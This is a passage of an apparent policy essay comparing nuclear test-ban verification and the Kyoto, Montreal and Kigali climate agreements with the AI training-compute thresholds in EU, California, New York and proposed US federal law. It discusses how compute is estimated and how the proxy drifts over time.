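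The Soviet figure of three inspections was political. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". He told Western visitors that he had used up his influence with his colleagues to get them to accept three.

According to the National Academies, some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough at home to propose it. President Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the military and the weapons laboratories opposed further concessions.

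Even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, they might not have reached a deal. They also disagreed about how many sealed automatic seismometers to place on Soviet soil, and they had not settled how an inspection would work. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably face similar arguments about access.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union ended the pause in testing in September 1961 and carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, including one of about 57 megatons. The United States also resumed testing, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war and made both leaders keener on an agreement.

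On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections and proposed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The West had suggested almost exactly this the previous August, but he had rejected it because it would have let underground tests continue. Once he dropped that objection, negotiators finished the treaty in only ten days.

### What the 1963 treaty achieved

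The Partial Test Ban Treaty (or Limited Test Ban Treaty) has no inspectors or control posts. Each country checks the others without entering their territory, using *national technical means*, which are its own satellites, sensors and air sampling. A country may test underground as long as no radioactive debris spreads beyond its borders.

The 1963 treaty's ban on tests that spread debris across borders works because the fallout that causes harm is also evidence of a violation. Debris that crosses a border gives other countries something to detect, and a test that releases none does not add to fallout, so the ban is tied more closely to the harm than most policies are.

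The nuclear powers could also accept a ban on open-air tests because they could continue testing underground, though at greater expense. Only three countries had to agree at first. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but far less than the superpowers had.

The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and has since fallen to about 0.005. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so even the peak was a small addition for most people, though those living near test sites received much more. Burr and Montford cite a tentative American government estimate from 2001 that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

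Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1963 treaty did not constrain the superpowers' development of nuclear weapons. They count over 1,500 underground tests by six countries in the following three decades, or about one a week.

The way Kennedy won support for the treaty made this more likely. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, would endorse it only if he promised a large underground testing programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. He agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

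The treaty also removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban, because most people had worried about fallout, which was now disappearing. Governments made little serious effort to negotiate one for the next 14 years.

The treaty ended one harm but left a larger one, the danger of nuclear war, about the same. It may even have delayed a complete ban, but none was available in July 1963. Khrushchev had just withdrawn his offer to allow inspections, and the Senate would probably have rejected a complete ban without them. If the three governments had held out for one, they would most likely have gone on testing in the atmosphere.

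### The 150-kiloton limit

The next treaty came about because President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev needed good news to announce at their summit in the summer of 1974. Their main arms agreement was not ready, and Nixon was in the middle of the Watergate scandal. On 3 July they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

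*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the Americans arrived at the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 treaty. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but before the Soviets had replied, his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised it to 150 because the secretary of defense would not accept less.

Seismic stations abroad could easily have monitored compliance with any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine therefore think that the United States most likely chose 150 kilotons because it would hardly affect American weapons work. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, whereas the Soviet Union had a remote site in the Arctic.

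The treaty did not take effect until the spring of 1976, and both countries could carry out larger tests until then. The United States tested designs with two to seven times the permitted yield, or roughly 300 to 1,050 kilotons. The director of one of its weapons laboratories later told Congress that these tests had provided the data needed for the next generation of warheads. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

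Like a compute threshold for AI, the 150-kiloton limit applied to a proxy. Governments cared about the military value of a test, which nobody can measure, so they limited its yield. Yield became a less useful proxy as missiles grew more accurate and no longer needed such powerful warheads, and as designers got better at predicting the yield of a large weapon from a smaller test. Between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

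Designers wanted to test close to the 150-kiloton limit but could not predict yields exactly, so the two countries agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1976 they signed a companion treaty covering "peaceful" explosions, which the Soviet Union hoped to use to dig canals. Without that treaty, either side could have tested a large warhead and called the test an engineering project.

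### How seismologists estimate yield

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first average the readings of many stations to get a magnitude, which is based on the logarithm of the size of the waves. They then convert the magnitude to kilotons with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield:

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The numbers A and B differ from place to place. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the vibration, so explosions there look small from far away. The rock under Alaska and Kazakhstan is cooler and lets more of the vibration through.

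LONGSHOT, an American nuclear test in Alaska in 1965, had a yield of 80 kilotons, but seismologists got 300 kilotons when they put its magnitude into the Nevada formula.

The same error would have made legal Soviet tests look like serious violations. Richards and Zavales give formulas for both countries' main sites:

| Site | A | B | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
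| Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

An analyst who put the Kazakh magnitude of 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

Seismologists can correct for the difference, most accurately when they know the yields of a few explosions at each site. The 1974 treaty required the two countries to exchange such data, but only once they had ratified it. The exchange didn't happen until 1988, and the United States didn't ratify the treaty until 1990.

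In 1976 the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. The Air Force's scientific advisers agreed in 1977 that it needed to correct its estimates for the rock, but they recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. They wanted never to underestimate a Soviet test, so they often overestimated tests near the limit. American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s. According to van der Vink and Paine, the best estimate of the correction puts all the Soviet tests within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit.

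Even with the right correction, single readings vary. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing a reading of 150 or below, and was just as likely to produce one above 600. It was therefore misleading for some officials to tell Congress that this margin of error would let the Soviet Union get away with 300-kiloton tests. A country that cheated repeatedly would almost certainly have produced some very suspicious readings.

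Analysts could also have reduced the scatter in their estimates by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If three independent methods are each accurate to a factor of two, the average of their results is accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. In 1988 the administration invited Soviet scientists to watch a demonstration in Nevada. The cable measurement gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismometers thousands of kilometres away gave 140. Both results were within the methods' normal error, so they proved little about which method was better. But the demonstration showed that if countries test right up to the limit, any method will sometimes measure a legal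 test as above the limit.

### Was verification the real obstacle?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that by the 1980s the main obstacle to a complete test ban was political. In their view, several American administrations wanted to keep developing new warheads and exaggerated how hard a ban would be to monitor to avoid admitting it. Neither was a neutral observer, since Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site.

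In talks on a complete test ban that began in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union largely solved the inspection problem. Each would accept ten sealed seismic stations, and either could ask to inspect a suspicious event. The other could refuse if it explained why, but an unconvincing explanation would suggest guilt. The National Academies report that the talks then slowed because the weapons laboratories opposed a ban and President Carter did not want to endanger another arms treaty in the Senate. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any hope of agreement.

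The Reagan administration said openly that it needed tests to develop new warheads and to check that old ones still worked, so better seismometers would not have changed its mind. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some officials valued CORRTEX, a method of measuring the yield of nuclear tests, because it would be useless under a complete ban and discussing it took time away from negotiating one. His account is particularly convincing because he opposed a test ban.

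The argument is weaker for 1963, because scientists then had little data and some of their doubts were sincere. The Soviet Union also did as much as the United States to prevent a deal on inspections. But Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and a complete ban was still almost 30 years away.

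Some disagreement about monitoring was also unavoidable. In the 1980s, supporters of a ban thought a good network could identify tests down to about one kiloton. Opponents put the figure at 10 to 20 kilotons, or up to 100 if the Soviet Union tested in underground cavities. No network can detect every tiny explosion, so governments had to judge how much an undetected test would matter, and people who valued testing tended to think it would matter a lot.

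The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organization, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of seismic, underwater, sound and radiation sensors. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the treaty in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026).

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because every country on a list of 44 must ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a funding shortage now threatens the monitoring.

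If monitoring had been the main obstacle, this network should have removed most of it. A full test ban is still not in force, which supports van der Vink and Paine. Countries have still almost stopped testing. The United States last tested in 1992, and *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) dates the last Chinese test to 1996, the last Indian and Pakistani tests to 1998 and the last North Korean test to 2017.

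This restraint may not last. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though it was unclear whether he meant explosive tests (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). He also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

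Latter's cavity is also being debated again. On 30 September 2026 the US NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled explosion China is accused of carrying out.

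## Climate policy and its economy-wide demands

When governments began negotiating over climate change in the early 1990s, the Montreal Protocol was a recent success, and many of the diplomats had worked on nuclear arms control. Climate change looked similar to ozone depletion because both involve gases from everyday activities building up in the atmosphere. But companies manufactured CFCs to sell, whereas most greenhouse gases are waste.

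Climate policy covers gases that have many more sources than CFCs had. Carbon dioxide comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. Methane leaks from gas wells and coal mines, and also comes from cattle, rice fields and rubbish dumps. Fertilized soil gives off nitrous oxide. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2015–2024 at a record average of 54.6 billion tonnes a year of *carbon dioxide equivalent*, which converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

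Fossil fuels supply about 80% of the world's energy, according to ozone historian Edward Parson's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (Legal Planet, 2026). Estimates vary with the counting method, but all are high. Fossil fuel companies also have fewer alternative products than CFC makers had, since a coal mine can produce only coal, whereas DuPont could switch to selling CFC substitutes.

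### Kyoto's national totals

The UN climate convention of 1992 contained no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added them for industrialized countries. It combined several greenhouse gases into a single total for each country, and it required these countries together to emit about 5% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. Sunstein lists cuts of 7% for the United States, 6% for Japan and 8% for the European Union, while Australia, Norway and Iceland could increase their emissions. Developing countries had no limits. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto had no trade sanctions.

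A national emissions total does not specify which activities must stop. A government could close coal plants, tax petrol, insulate houses, collect methane from rubbish dumps or buy another country's unused permits. This freedom should make cuts cheaper, because each country can start with the easiest ones. But it also left every government to work out a policy for its whole economy, and some could meet their targets without any climate policy.

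Russia, for example, only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level. By 1997 they had already fallen to about 70% of that level because its economy had shrunk, and Kyoto let it sell the difference. Germany's emissions were 10% below their 1990 level by then, after East German industry collapsed. Emissions across the industrialized countries fell by 5.9% between 1990 and 2003, but that figure combines a 37% fall in Central and Eastern Europe with rises elsewhere, including 42% in Spain, 24% in Canada and 13% in the United States, which never ratified the treaty. The limits did not apply until 2008, so Spain and Canada were not yet in breach.

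### What Kyoto would have cost

Sunstein takes his cost and benefit figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. For the United States, in billions of 1990 dollars, they are:

| | All parties comply with Kyoto | United States complies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the US | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefits | −313 | −325 |

The world as a whole would also have lost from Kyoto, with estimated benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion. The benefits were small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. It did not limit the fast-growing emissions of China and India, and it required richer countries to cut theirs only slightly below 1990 levels.

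Estimates of Kyoto's cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion, if countries could trade emissions permits worldwide, to $852 billion, if they could not trade effectively. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to the average family's energy bill. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household, which Sunstein considers wildly inflated. Officials could estimate the cost of giving up CFCs by studying each use in turn, but to estimate Kyoto's cost they first had to guess where the cuts would take place.

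Two replies to Sunstein appeared in 2008. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw argues that the figures are too speculative to mean anything, because nobody can say how likely a catastrophe such as the end of the Gulf Stream is, many losses have no price, and the results depend heavily on how much weight future generations get. He also points out that Kyoto was supposed to be the first of several treaties. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until richer ones showed that they would cut their own emissions, so an estimate for Kyoto alone leaves out whatever it might have led to. This objection about Kyoto is reasonable, since an estimate for Montreal's first cuts would also have missed the phase-out that followed, although those cuts looked well worth making on their own.

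Magraw, a US government official for most of the period, also denies that cost-benefit analysis did much to shape American policy. He puts more weight on hostility to regulation and international treaties. By several accounts, when one of his staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush replied that it "wouldn't be cool". But Sunstein claims only that politicians had a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little. They could have had that sense without reading any economics, so Magraw's account does not refute him.

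In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan agree that countries weigh their own costs and benefits, but think the damage estimates understate the worst outcomes. Nordhaus and Boyer allowed for a possible loss of a quarter of the world's income, but converted this risk into a much smaller, certain loss. Orszag and Dinan would instead treat emission cuts as insurance, which can be worth buying even if the disaster is unlikely.

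They also doubt Sunstein's remedy, a worldwide permit market that includes China. To persuade China to join, other countries would have to give it enough permits to cover its growth. The United States would then get fewer permits and pay more, which would make the treaty even less attractive to it. Their figures for the five largest emitters, which they take from Sunstein, show how awkward the incentives were:

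| | Share of world emissions in 2000 | Loss from 2.5 °C of warming, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 0.22% |
| European Union | 14.0% | 2.83% |
| Russia | 5.7% | −0.65% (a gain) |
| India | 5.6% | 4.93% |

Five governments, a group small enough to negotiate together, were responsible for about 60% of emissions. But the two largest emitters expected to lose relatively little from warming, and India, which expected to lose the most, was the poorest of the five. By contrast, the United States had used almost half of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s and expected very large benefits from giving them up.

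### "The Wrong Trousers"

Prins and Rayner argue in *The Wrong Trousers* (2007) that Kyoto failed because its designers copied treaties and programmes that had solved simpler problems. The title comes from an animated film in which mechanical trousers march their wearer off where he doesn't want to go.

They identify three models that climate negotiators drew on. The negotiators took two things from the ozone treaties, the sequence of a general convention followed by a protocol with targets and the use of a scientific advisory panel. Permit trading came from an American acid rain programme that let power companies buy and sell the right to emit sulphur dioxide. The third model was START, the treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear warheads. It made targets, timetables and mutual checks look like a proven method.

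The agreements on CFCs, acid rain and nuclear arms (START) all dealt with narrower problems than climate change. A few companies made CFCs. The acid rain programme covered one gas from one industry, under a single legal system that could enforce the rules. START involved two governments and a technology that they controlled directly and had no wish to use. Prins and Rayner call such problems "tame", meaning they may be complicated but have a clear end point. They call climate change "wicked", because people cannot agree on what the problem is without first agreeing on how to solve it. They would replace the single climate treaty with many smaller efforts, including energy research and adaptation to a warmer climate.

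The influence of the ozone treaties is easy to see, since the institutions match almost piece by piece. The evidence for START's influence is thinner and consists mainly of people's careers. Al Gore, for example, was known as a senator for his work on both national security and the environment, and his security adviser Leon Fuerth later advised him on environmental matters too. Prins and Rayner also repeat the claim, which Parson disputes, that CFC makers were confident of having substitutes when the treaty began.

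The Kyoto Protocol copied the outline of the Montreal Protocol but left out most of what made Montreal work, including the limits on supply and the restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. Kyoto's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a closer copy would have worked.

### HFCs and methane

HFCs, the coolants that replaced CFCs, allow a fairly direct comparison because both treaties have dealt with them. Some HFCs warm the planet thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

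The Kyoto Protocol counted HFCs together with other greenhouse gases. It also let richer countries meet their targets by paying for emissions cuts in poorer ones, where some factories earned credits by burning HFCs instead of releasing them. Prins and Rayner call this practice a scam and say it accounted for two-thirds of all payments under the scheme up to 2012.

In 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to limit the production and consumption of HFCs. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that substitutes already existed for many uses, so limits on supply suited these gases better than the climate treaties' limits on emissions. A July draft of the same note by the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat gives the schedule in more detail:

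| Countries | First steps | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Most richer countries | 10% cut by 2019, 40% by 2024 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | Freeze in 2024, cuts from 2029 | 80% by 2045 |
| Ten very hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia | Freeze in 2028, cuts from 2032 | 85% by 2047 |

The hottest countries got more time to cut HFCs because some alternatives work less well in high temperatures. The target is narrow even by the Montreal Protocol's standards, since refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps caused 91% of HFC emissions in 2020, and three chemicals made up more than 80% of the total.

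So far the amendment seems to be working. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and all but one of the richer countries met their first targets. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026).

Funding is a weaker point. The parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 to help developing countries, about half of it left over from earlier years. Their expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported earlier that month. The United States used to provide a quarter of the fund's money, but Congress has stopped the payments. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) also forecast that the US Environmental Protection Agency would delay its domestic rules on HFCs, though the law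 behind them was still in force and much of the industry supported it.

The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid 0.1 °C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5 °C by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites a range of 0.3 to 0.5 °C from a 2022 scientific assessment. This is a large effect for one family of chemicals, and far more than the 0.03 °C that Nordhaus and Boyer expected from Kyoto. The comparison is inexact, however, because much of Kigali's benefit comes from preventing growth in HFC emissions, which would otherwise have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050. The cuts should prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or about a year and a half of the world's current emissions from all sources.

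Kigali is thus a bounded lever for HFCs, but it does not address most of the causes of climate change. Even for many air conditioners and refrigerators, generating the electricity they use over their lifetime causes more warming than the refrigerant they leak.

Methane offers some narrow targets too. Operators can seal leaking pipelines or collect and sell the gas from coal mines, but farmers have no equally simple way to cut methane from cattle. Prins and Rayner suggest that Methane to Markets, a Bush administration programme, may have reduced emissions more than all of Kyoto. Their source is a magazine article from February 2005, the month Kyoto came into force and almost three years before its limits applied, so the comparison is hardly fair.

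### Parson's proposal to limit fossil fuels

In April 2026, more than 50 governments met in Santa Marta, Colombia, to plan how to phase out coal, oil and gas. Parson urged them to follow the Montreal Protocol much more closely than the Kyoto Protocol had.

He would start with a club of the most ambitious states, since a process that includes everyone gives a veto to countries that want to block progress. The club would limit the production and use of fossil fuels, which governments can see and count. He regards "net emissions" as too easy to manipulate, because countries can offset today's emissions with promises to remove carbon later. The limits would start near current levels and tighten to zero by a fixed date. As that date approached, an expert body would review requests for temporary exemptions for essential uses.

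Parson's main argument is that fossil fuel producers resist climate policy because they believe they can keep their business going indefinitely. He thinks that if they became convinced it would end, they would put their money and expertise into finding another business, as the chemical companies did when they saw that CFCs would be phased out.

The argument that producers can switch to substitutes is less convincing for fossil fuels than for CFCs. An oil company can invest in wind farms, but it has no particular advantage in running them, whereas DuPont was well placed to make new coolants. A country that depends on oil revenue has even fewer options. Producers might also respond to a deadline by selling as much as they can before it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union hurried to test large warheads before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. Caps that start near current output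 would prevent this only in participating countries.

The club would also need a way to deal with non-members, which could sell more fuel as members produced less and attract factories as members used less. Parson hopes that a large enough club would give others reasons to join, but his outline does not include trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. The club could easily refuse to import coal and oil, but refusing goods made with them would mean giving up most trade with non-members.

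### Hard to define or costly to give up

The main cause of climate change is easy to identify, though the problem may be "wicked" in the sense that people disagree about what to do. That cause is the fossil carbon in coal, oil and gas, and chemists can measure how much carbon a fuel contains. Each tonne of carbon that burns completely produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whether it burns in a car or a power station. Governments already record and tax fuel at mines, wells, ports and refineries. These sites are much more numerous than CFC factories were, but far less numerous than exhaust pipes and chimneys. Sunstein reports that burning fossil fuels accounted for well over 95% of American carbon dioxide emissions in 2004, so fossil carbon is also a policy target closely tied to the harm.

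Some parts of climate policy are hard to define. For example, nobody can be sure whether a factory that sells credits would have cut its emissions anyway. But these difficulties come largely from the decision to count net emissions and allow offsets, and a limit on fuel would avoid many of them.

Prakash (2026), in *Climate Change, Governance Failures, and Public Administration*, also argues that the problem is clear and that governments have the tools to address it. He blames the lack of progress on costs that fall heavily on groups such as coal miners and households struggling with energy bills, and on the suspicion that other countries are not doing their share. One of his examples is Canada's consumer carbon tax, which was about as simple as climate policy gets. Mark Carney, a former UN envoy for climate finance, abolished it within hours of becoming prime minister in March 2025 because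 voters blamed it for high energy prices.

A treaty that limited only coal, oil and gas would be short, but it would still make demands on the whole economy. Drivers, steelmakers and power companies would have to find another source of energy, and many would need new equipment. CFCs also seemed to be everywhere in 1980, but most of their users eventually needed only a different gas in a similar machine. If replacing fossil fuels became that easy, governments could define fossil carbon much as they would today, and far fewer people would object to the limits.

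## Training-compute thresholds in law

Fossil carbon is easy to measure, but governments struggle to limit it because people need the energy. AI lawmakers have so far avoided that difficulty by regulating large training runs without capping their size. The European Union, California and New York have each set a training-compute threshold above which developers must carry out certain duties, such as publishing a safety plan, but may train models of any size if they do.

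### Counting training compute

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive the usual formula for training compute from what happens to each token. The model first processes the token, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So:

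training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is close to this example. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which adds little when the training passages are short. An inspector with access to a developer's records could also calculate the total from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long, and check it against the formula's result.

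Outsiders often have neither set of numbers. Epoch AI then has to infer a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times the true figure. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had little more than remarks about its cost, which implied between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range covers almost the entire gap between the EU's threshold and California's. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model exceeds California's threshold.

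Training compute can be defined fairly well, but regulators can check it only if they can see the records. A customs officer, by contrast, could identify a drum of CFC-12 without the manufacturer's help.

### What the laws require

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

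The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses *systemic risk* if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A model can also qualify through "high-impact capabilities", whatever its compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model should not be classified this way. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Act requires less of smaller general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

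California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a *framework* that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

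New York's RAISE Act is now almost a copy of California's law. The original bill applied only to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Legislators replaced that test with California's definition. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

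The duties are light. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what a developer must publish about a new model, including its release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California and New York require identical frameworks and reports. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, which Davis Polk expects to share enforcement with the state's attorney general.

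| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents | In force, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish reports and a framework, report incidents | In force |
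| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Almost the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10²⁶ | Similar, plus audits and outside verification | Not passed |

All five thresholds trigger obligations, but none forbids training a model above it or requires a licence to do so. A company that writes a thorough framework, finds an alarming risk and reports it properly has done much of what California's law requires, and the threshold itself does not stop the model. Publicity might make the company more careful, and a false report would expose it to penalties.

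### Congress and the state laws

Technology companies prefer a single national rule, and for two years they have asked Congress for *pre-emption*, a federal law that overrides state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the effort so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

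Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then tried to combine pre-emption with federal safety rules. Their June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses California's line of 10²⁶ operations and adds two tests based on money. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

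| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Publish a framework, register, pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Give a federally licensed verifier continuing access |

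The FRONTIER Act also comes closer to a prohibition than any law now in force. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The compute threshold determines which models this power covers, but the Secretary would need evidence about a particular model to issue an order against it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

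The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the targets were the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois measure. On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. The new text is not yet public. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no progress beyond referral to two House committees, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. For now, only state laws set legally binding compute thresholds in the United States.

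### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI's published list, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 22 are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, which came later, brings the number above 10²⁶ to at least three.

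The numbers must be higher now, though forecasts are less reliable than a count. Epoch AI extrapolated in 2025 that there would be around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If that prediction is right, the EU's threshold will cover several times as many models as it did in 2025, without any change in the law.

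These are still small numbers beside the millions of people and firms that use AI, and a few companies account for many of the models, so compute thresholds apply to a fairly concentrated group. But the EU's threshold now covers more than the most advanced models. GPT-4's training compute of roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP was exceptional when the model appeared in 2023, but Grok-3 used about 22 times as much two years later.

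### Why the proxy drifts

Developers keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability by improving training methods, data and model designs. If that compute fell threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A model that would have been above California's threshold at the start would then be just above the EU's.

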